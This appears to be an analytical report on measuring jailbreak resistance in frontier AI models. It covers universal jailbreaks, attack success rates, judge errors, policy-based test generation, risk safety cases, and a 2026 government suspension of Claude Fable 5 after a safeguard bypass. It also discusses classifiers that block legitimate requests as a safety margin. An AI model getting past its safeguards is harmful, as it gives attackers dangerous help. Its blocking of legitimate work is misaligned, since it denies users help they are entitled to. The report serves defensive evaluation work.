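FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop every known or easily found version of the listed attacks from reliably getting usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several leading developers already use and have described publicly, so a developer that fails it is behind its competitors. Passing doesn't certify that a model is secure, because the standard leaves out whole classes of attack.

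Developers get no credit under this standard for a good written policy. Timm and colleagues advise them to monitor the model's reasoning and internal activations, run separate filters on requests and answers, and train models to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's. They also advise testing combinations of attacks and turning each jailbreak found into a reusable test. FAR.AI specialises in finding jailbreaks, but most of this advice concerns general safeguards, and it does not recommend blocking the successful attacks one by one.

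### Later and broader measurements

The companies have since released newer models, and other testers have measured some of them. Gray Swan, a security startup that keeps its test questions private, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, it reported a chance of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons, and 2.9% and 6.2% on biological weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking chemical weapons help would have an even chance of success after about 49 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon.

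From November 16 to 27, Gray Swan also ran a public competition that covered 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Google last changed its general policy in December 2024, so the same wording covered both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Neon. Running the same attacks on both models would show how much protection changed under that wording. But FAR.AI counted techniques that work across a whole domain, while Gray Swan measures single attempts, so comparing their scores doesn't show whether Google's safeguards improved.

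The most recent broad test for hacking comes from Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes running 1,849 human-written prompts on six models in September 2026. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two of them were under 1%.

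A written ban does little by itself, and this is clearest with open-weight models. The 2024 policy comparison found that Meta's licence for its open Llama models listed security and operational risks in more detail than the terms for its own AI service, even though Meta has far less power to enforce the licence.

Oathout and colleagues also point out that a hacking policy needs to specify more than the topic of a request, because the topic is a poor guide to the harm. An explanation of ransomware is less harmful than working ransomware, for example, though both have the same topic. Scale AI therefore grades what the user asked for separately from what the model supplied. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-level failure if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. A tester could not grade either answer using a policy that only banned "hacking".

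MLCommons, a group that develops shared tests for AI, has measured the difference between ordinary behaviour and behaviour under attack across many more models. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a draft benchmark, version 0.5, and defines a "Resilience Gap":

gap = safety score on ordinary requests − safety score under attack

The same automated judge grades both sets of answers. Across 39 text models, the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 received a lower grade. Five systems that also accept images lost an average of 25.27 points. The most effective attack varied widely between systems.

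The gap between a model's safety scores with and without attacks helps identify models that behave well only until someone attacks them, but it is less useful for choosing the safest model. A hypothetical model whose score fell from 95% to 75% would have a larger gap than one whose score fell from 50% to 45%, but it would still be much safer under attack.

MLCommons later published a system for classifying attacks, without new scores, partly because organisations were using the same name for results from different sets of attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is an example of the problem. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that single-message attacks succeeded against it 2.74% of the time and multi-message attacks 24.68%. 0DIN's *LLM rankings* put it first for risk, with 492 successes in 1,385 attempts, or 36%. Yet F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gave the same model the fourth-best security score.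 A buyer who saw only one of these results could conclude that GPT-5.4 was among the most secure models or among the riskiest. All three companies sell security products or services.

### How much the comparison can settle

The FAR.AI results are strong evidence against relying on a policy's wording alone. All four companies prohibited the kinds of misuse tested, and their models recognised nearly all the requests as harmful, but dozens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks worked on two of the models. Longer or more explicit rules didn't predict better resistance either, though four companies are too few to establish a pattern. OpenAI's model had no universal jailbreaks, although the company's policy used one-line bans. SpaceXSI's policy explicitly named biological and chemical weapons, but its model did worse than Google's, even though Google's general policy didn't mention weapons.

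Advocates of general policies can fairly reply that terms of service are only the public part of a company's policy. Anthropic trains its filters from a much longer written list, and OpenAI trains its models on the text of detailed safety rules. Both companies could credit that work for their results. To test this claim, researchers would need to compare the rules companies use in training, which are often unpublished, and know how much effort each company put into enforcing them.

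Supporters of finding and fixing specific failures can just as reasonably claim credit for the strongest safeguards. Timm and colleagues attribute these safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, beginning with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent two months later. During that time, outside testers repeatedly broke both companies' safeguards and the companies repaired them. But both of the strongest models had broad safeguards as well as jailbreak testing, so their success isn't evidence that either approach contributed more.

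The companies differ in other ways, including how willing they are to block legitimate work. Every request in FAR.AI's test was harmful, so a model that refused all questions would have tied for first place. The researchers also scored only the answers, not whether a company would later have noticed the attacker and closed the account, so the test has little bearing on the case for monitoring.

Cisco came closer to a controlled comparison. It tested Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode on and off, under otherwise identical conditions, and found that the success rate of attacks spread over several messages was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning on. The company and its policy were the same in both cases. This one setting, which users of an application built on the model might never see, made more difference than many companies could hope to make by rewriting their policies. But the comparison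 covers only one model, and reasoning mode is neither a general safety policy nor a form of jailbreak testing.

To compare the two approaches, a developer could make several copies of one model and give them all the same written policy. One team would spend a fixed amount of time and computing on training and filters meant to cover whole categories of misuse. A second would spend the same amount on finding and fixing specific jailbreaks, and a third would split it between the two. An untouched copy would serve as the baseline. To test the effect of the policy's wording separately, two teams could train copies by the same method, one using a short rule and the other a detailed one.

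The developer would have to set every copy to refuse the same share of legitimate requests, or the strictest copy would have an unfair advantage. Outside attackers would spend equal time on each copy without knowing which was which. They would need to be free to adapt, and some of their methods should be new to all the teams, since the repair team would otherwise do well just by having seen the methods before. The results should include narrow jailbreaks as well as universal ones, and the experiment would need repeating on other models.

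Anthropic partly compared the two approaches when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without its classifiers, but it didn't put the same effort into fixing individual jailbreaks on another copy. Outside testers such as FAR.AI can't run the full comparison on closed models because they can't retrain them. A developer would have to build the copies and let outsiders attack them.

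## What a clean test result proves

When FAR.AI's testers tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, none worked as a universal jailbreak. A clean result like this only puts an upper limit on how common failures are likely to be. That limit can be surprisingly high, so the result doesn't show that universal jailbreaks are extremely rare, let alone that they don't exist.

### Zero failures in 1,000 tries

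Suppose that a fraction p of all possible attacks would work, and a tester picks n of them at random. Each pick fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

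p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n random tries produce no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 tries. Timm and colleagues calculate that their attack components combine into more than 100 million valid variants, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. Their result is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

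The figure of 300,000 depends on every variant having had the same chance of selection, which wasn't quite the case. The researchers spread the 1,000 attacks evenly over 23 core strategies and chose the other components at random, so a strategy with few variants got as many tries as one with many. The 0.3% is still a fair upper limit on the average success rate across the strategies, but it converts to 300,000 only if each strategy has about the same number of variants.

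The test included only about 43 tries of each strategy. If nearly 7% of one strategy's variants were universal jailbreaks, the test would still have had a 5% chance of missing them all. If that strategy accounted for most of the 100 million variants, there could be millions of undiscovered jailbreaks.

The 500 expert-guided attacks don't lower the ceiling, because the rule applies only to random picks. But the same expert's attacks succeeded far more often than random ones on Grok and Gemini, so their complete failure on Sol and Claude Fable 5 is probably more reassuring than 500 further random failures would be.

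Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to estimate a minimum price of about $14,000 for a universal jailbreak on the two strongest models, treating the pool as if it had contained about three such jailbreaks.

A clean result doesn't cover attacks outside the pool tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated July 9, and FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of July 13. On August 3, AI Frontiers reported that a universal jailbreak had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. UK AISI had also found universal hacking jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch, and so before FAR.AI's clean result, but OpenAI may have fixed those by the time FAR.AI tested.

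Similarly, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 during the week of June 29, although UK AISI had developed one in six hours earlier in the year. Testing a random sample of fixed attacks can't establish an upper limit on what a specialist might find by adapting to each refusal.

### When attackers keep trying

Even a low success rate can be dangerous when attackers try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

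1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Gray Swan estimated that each attempt to get chemical weapons help from GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of success. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 50 attempts and about 94% after 200.

Suppose attackers will make k attempts in total, and a developer wants less than a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.01/k. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 ÷ (0.01/k), or 300 × k, random trials with no successful attack. For 1,000 attempts, the developer would need 300,000 such trials.

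Automated testing can reach numbers like that, but a popular model may face far more than 1,000 attempts. A developer can reduce the number of attempts by banning suspicious accounts, or limit the harm from each success. Either measure makes the required testing standard more realistic.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make the attacker's chances lower or higher than the formula gives. A 1.4% average might mean that every prompt has a 1.4% chance each time, or that 1.4% of prompts always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by resending a failed prompt 50 times. Safeguards can also get stricter during an attack. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that suspends accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests and updates its models every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks.

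An attacker's chances rise if they learn something about the safeguard from each refusal. Their chances rise even more after the first success, because they can reuse the prompt or share it with others, who may succeed on their first try.

A thousand slight variations on one jailbreak idea may all fail for the same reason, so testing them provides much less evidence than testing a thousand different ideas. FAR.AI spread its tests evenly over 23 strategies, which makes it harder to estimate how many variants might work but makes the sample more diverse.

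### Mistakes by the judge

The calculations so far assume that testers recognise successful attacks. In large tests, another AI system usually decides whether an answer was harmful, and it can be badly wrong.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench, a public collection of tests for harmful behaviour. Three people labelled each answer, and Gao used the majority verdict. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose chat models instructed to grade the answers.

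Gao measured each judge's precision, the share of answers it called harmful that really were, and its recall, the share of harmful answers it flagged. The human majority called 270 of the answers harmful, so these two figures also determine the attack success rate each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
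| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A developer using the last judge could have reported that attacks almost never worked, even though nearly half of the answers were harmful. The chat models were also easy to mislead. When Gao changed how harmful answers were presented but left the harmful content intact, the chat models reversed between 57% and 100% of their correct verdicts, while the classifier reversed only 3.4%.

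Gao used small, open models and did not try to improve their instructions, so these results probably overstate the problem for a well-resourced developer. But stronger judges can also disagree widely. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five leading models judged the same 6,840 attempts, and the share they labeled harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%.

Automated graders can also err in either direction, counting too many successful attacks or too few. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that its main judge agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 answers, and that all five mistakes exaggerated the attackers' success. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026), a person reviewed 618 answers, mostly ones on which the automated grader was inconsistent or undecided. The person counted 494 successful attacks, while the grader counted 402.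 In one of the paper's experiments, the person's labels replaced the grader's on 584 of 2,400 results. The corrections went in both directions, and the attack success rate rose by no more than six percentage points for any safeguard.

For a clean result, the errors that matter are missed successes. A judge that exaggerates would have reported failures, so it can't be the reason for finding none. If a judge catches only a fraction r of the real successes, the ceiling rises from 3/n to

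p ≈ 3/(n × r)

With the weakest judge in Gao's study, 1,000 clean results would be compatible with a true success rate of about 5%, instead of 0.3%.

Timm and colleagues checked their automated scoring against human labels on 600 answers. It wrongly counted only 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. This greatly affects their count of universal jailbreaks, which had to score at least 75% across a domain. If the scoring made errors at the same rate on every request, an attack that really worked on 75% of them would score about 58% and fail to qualify. It would have to work on about 98% to average a score of 75%.

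FAR.AI probably undercounted universal jailbreaks, as the researchers acknowledge, because its scoring missed some successful attempts. The ranking of the models looks more reliable than the count, since the scoring missed similar shares of successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The miss rate for the strongest systems is unknown, because the researchers reviewed 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks after rechecking disputed labels.

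Human labels are also imperfect. Reviewers rechecked the 84 answers where the automated scoring and the first human label disagreed. Without seeing either verdict, they reversed the human label in 18 cases.

### What the NIST proof proves

More testing can lower the upper limit on a safeguard's failure rate, but it can't prove that the safeguard has no failures. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that seemed to rule out a mathematical guarantee as well. Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who wrote it, said it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. CybersecAsia reported this as an argument that robustness is mathematically impossible.

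The theorem itself proves something narrower. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev considers a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. He then takes a prompt x that a policy blocks, and a statement of this form:

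Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. If prompts can be any length, a policy blocks infinitely many of them, so it must block some that no program of n bits or fewer outputs.

Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through every prompt and possible proof until it found a pair the checker accepted, and output that prompt. The program would need only fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, so for large n it would be shorter than n bits. This contradicts the statement, which says that no program shorter than n bits outputs the prompt. So there are true statements of this form that the checker can never verify.

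The checker can't prove how long a program must be to output a certain prompt, x. That is a different question from whether x is harmful or a filter would stop it. Vassilev chose x from the prompts that the policy already blocks.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. A filter that refuses every prompt is a counterexample. No prompt could get past it, but the theorem still applies to it, because there would still be facts about program length that no checker could verify.

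Such a filter would be useless. A more realistic claim is that no filter can stop every harmful prompt and still allow every legitimate one. That may well be true, but proving it would require saying which prompts are harmful and which are legitimate, a distinction Vassilev's proof doesn't use.

The first version of the theorem also assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. Real models accept only a limited amount of text, so Vassilev offers a second version for a finite number of prompts. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, so it is not a limitation that the checker doesn't accept it. His practical argument is stronger and doesn't rely on Gödel's work, because real models have far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

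Even if Vassilev's broader conclusion is right, it would show only that at least one working prompt exists, not how many there are or how hard they are to find. He says the proof gives attackers no method for finding one. He recommends continuing to red-team, updating the safeguards, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds, to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Test results support this advice better than the theorem does. Researchers broke all 12 of the published defences they tested in 2025, and UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

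### Turning a policy into tests

Two methods can make test results more informative, though neither guarantees that no failures remain. Both need a general policy that defines misuse and specific tests of whether the safeguards prevent it.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, describe a system called POLARIS that generates tests from the text of a policy. It borrows from software engineering, where testers often derive tests from a description of what a program should do. POLARIS first splits each policy into single rules. "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules, for example. A language model then translates each rule into a logical statement. The firearms rule might become

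for all x and y: User(x) and Firearm(y) and Distributes(x, y) ⇒ Violation(rule 2)

In words, if any user distributes any firearm, that violates rule 2.

POLARIS then connects the people, objects and actions from all the rules in one graph. It merges terms that mean nearly the same thing, such as "client" and "user", and uses a language model to suggest links that the policies don't state, such as one between a chemistry laboratory and the chemicals likely to be in it. A random path through the graph gives an outline of a violation, which may combine several rules. Another model turns the outline into questions in ordinary language. Each question comes with a record of the rules it is based on, so a tester can see which parts of the policy a model has failed on and which parts nobody has tested.

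Lu and colleagues built their graph from 16 policies by nine AI companies, along with the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. They report that POLARIS covered more of the policies and exposed more failures than established methods.

The researchers also compared POLARIS's questions with ten existing test sets, counting an existing question as covered if POLARIS had produced one close enough in meaning. By the loosest of three standards for closeness, POLARIS covered between 88% and 100% of each set. By the strictest, it covered between 9% and 97%. SOS-Bench, the set with the lowest coverage under the strictest standard, had 95% coverage under the loosest, so the claim of broad coverage depends heavily on the chosen standard.

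The comparison of failures also favours POLARIS, because Lu and colleagues counted total failures rather than the share of questions that caused a failure. A system that can easily write many questions will tend to do well on that measure. They argue that the total matters more when the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible, which is reasonable for a developer looking for things to fix. But they tested older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

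A general safety policy mainly helps with interpreting a clean result by letting the developer report it rule by rule. If a model answered 300 randomly generated questions about one rule without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate for questions of that kind below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A reader who saw only an overall result for 300 questions couldn't tell if 290 of them concerned one rule and none concerned another.

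POLARIS inherits any gaps in the policy, though, and a language model has to interpret vague wording before translating it into logic. Lu and colleagues also distinguish their method from the search for jailbreaks. A model can pass a thorough test of its rules and still comply when jailbroken, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in FAR.AI's tests after refusing nearly every plain request. A developer could use POLARIS to choose the forbidden requests, then have red-teamers try to get the model to answer them.

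### From test effort to estimated risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI and its collaborators developed one for misuse safeguards because developers had no systematic way to decide what a red-team result meant for a release. The developer has to show that the model, with its safeguards, keeps the expected harm below a chosen threshold, but doesn't have to show that no jailbreak exists.

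The example by Clymer and colleagues concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Red-teamers first measure how many harmful requests they can get answered per hour spent evading the safeguards. The developer then combines these results with estimates of how long novices would be willing to keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed after a given amount of time.

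Suppose 100 novices attempt a serious cyberattack each year. Ninety give up after a month, and ten persist for a year.

| Situation | Chance of success after a month | Chance of success after a year | Expected successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29 |
| Model without safeguards | 1% | 6% | 1.50 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.2% | 3% | 0.48 |

The model adds 1.21 expected attacks a year without safeguards and 0.19 with them, on top of the 0.29 that would happen anyway. A developer whose threshold was 0.25 added attacks a year could release the model with safeguards, even though some attackers would get past them, but a developer whose threshold was 0.1 would have to improve the safeguards first.

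Clean results give this calculation a lower limit on the average effort needed to find a jailbreak. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on its final 2026 classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, the rule of three means the rate could still be as high as one per 579 hours. A cautious developer would use 579 hours as the average search time in its risk estimate, rather than assume that the search could never succeed.

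The weakest inputs are the estimates of how attackers behave. Clymer and colleagues would get some of them by surveying experts. In the example above, doubling the number of novices would double the added risk, however carefully the developer had tested the safeguards. The developer also has to show that novices following one route are the only serious concern. If a well-funded criminal group could use the same model, the developer would need a separate argument about that group.

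Published jailbreaks are another difficulty, because later attackers can use them instead of finding their own. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It also estimates how much risk would build up if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and must be able to correct the problem before the total risk crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for the correction but call that figure arbitrary. A developer that needed longer would have to leave a larger margin of safety when it released the model.

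## What one jailbreak should lead to: the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, after researchers reported a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The government and Anthropic had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a restriction, so they argued about it over the phone.

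### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday, June 9. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working to block access to the model's most dangerous hacking abilities.

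Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy had raised the matter during a White House call about something else. A source for Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

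On Friday, officials consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three times. Amodei argued that such a specific bypass was less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The officials were not persuaded, and a person familiar with Anthropic says they gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

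That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick let a group of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

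### The government's reasons

Lutnick's formal reason was the risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to teiss, a cybersecurity news site. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, denied that a phone call had prompted the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

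One official, speaking anonymously, told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because none had surpassed Mythos's level of ability. This is a serious argument, because a gap in safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards. If Amazon's researchers could get past those safeguards within days, officials could reasonably wonder what a hostile government might be able to do.

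Other evidence also pointed to gaps in the safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5. According to that documentation, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, so the finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal one.

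Officials were also worried about who was using Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials imposed the controls partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations.

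This concern would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Doubts about the trusted organisations that had Mythos 5 would be a reason to take it away from them, but a way past Fable 5's safeguards would not, because they already had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. When Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). So the order was probably based on more than Amazon's report, as Kessler said.

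The last reason was how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he had refused. *How a warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Sacks had repeatedly clashed with Anthropic. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denies that Anthropic refused to resolve the issue.

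A developer's willingness to act matters because a flaw is more dangerous if nobody intends to repair it. But a 90-minute deadline was too short to test that willingness by asking for a repair. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to review the evidence, train a new classifier and get the model back online. Withdrawing the models was the only thing it could have done in 90 minutes.

### Anthropic's reply

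On the night of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a widely used model. Anthropic wrote that applying that standard to every company would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The testing record supports this argument. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious, in system after system, and developers kept those systems available while they worked on fixes.

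But the argument doesn't show that this particular jailbreak was harmless. To show that, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

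If Anthropic's tests were accurate, these answers gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that result, and the comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. It didn't show whether the same technique would have made Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models miss. Amazon's report provided little evidence on this either, because the researchers had tested the models on publicly known flaws and on others they had planted.

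That description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic gave her the report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the model was doing ordinary defensive work. Defenders need AI to help them find a flaw, repair it and test the repair.

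Moussouris and Anthropic agreed that the order was a mistake, but they describe the resulting code differently. Moussouris calls it scripts for testing repairs, while Anthropic calls one example a demonstration of an exploit. Both descriptions can be accurate, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of what defenders need from these models than of how serious the jailbreak was.

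### The repair

Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more legitimate coding and debugging requests. Moussouris had correctly predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. Moussouris had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix it, which was too strong if blocking one technique counts as a fix. The day after Fable 5 returned, Moussouris published a follow-up arguing that the United States was still slowing defenders down.

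Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse the request, an attacker may still get most of what Amazon's researchers obtained. The repair does stop people from using that technique to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities, which was the better reason to worry about the technique.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, rapid notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. According to press accounts during the dispute, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. The government settled for much less, since the new classifier didn't always stop even the reported technique.

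According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the department restricted it.

### What the filters should block

After restoring access, Anthropic published a detailed account of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that the same help is useful to both attackers and defenders.

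| Category | Intended treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Block | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data |
| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find |
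| Benign | Allow | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack |

Anthropic prohibits the first group because those activities help attackers far more than defenders, even though defenders use some of them. High-risk requests include those from the bank's consultant, whose work is legitimate only because the bank gave permission.

The rule for finding flaws depends on what other companies' models can do. If a competitor releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, the same request to find it can move from high-risk to low-risk. A classifier can't detect this change from the request alone, so the developer has to keep testing other models and retrain the classifier as those models improve.

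By these categories, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was low-risk, because other models could find the same flaws. The exploit demonstration is harder for Anthropic to justify, because it classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Fable 5's classifiers arguably should have stopped that answer, even if it was no help to an attacker who had another model.

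### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might do this. Suppose answering a harmful request does damage H, blocking a legitimate one does damage B, and a given request has probability p of being harmful. Blocking does less expected damage when

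p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + H)

If a harmful answer is 99 times as damaging as a wrongful refusal, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Most requests near that cut-off will be legitimate. As models become more capable, harmful answers become more damaging and the cut-off falls, so the developer refuses more legitimate users.

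Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests inside the margin. Universal jailbreaks and the more serious narrow ones unlock behaviour that the classifiers are meant to prevent. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 to be minor.

With a larger safety margin, the filter blocks more harmless requests, so more of the jailbreaks that testers find will be harmless too. An official who hears only that someone got past the safeguards can't tell whether the jailbreak was harmful. Anthropic is partly responsible for this confusion, because it chose to block harmless requests and then had to explain why unblocking one of them didn't matter.

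Classifiers were only part of Anthropic's plan, which was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. For this reason it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, which it says has hurt its relations with them.

Those records could have helped during the dispute. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. Investigators could have searched the records for other uses of the technique, although identifying the people behind an account would have been harder. Fable 5 was days old, so 30 days of records should have covered all its use since launch.

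### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic also published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A finding gets a score on each of four axes.

| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
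| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can be very easy to use and still help only novice hackers. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain, because an attacker can't tell which answers are correct without the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

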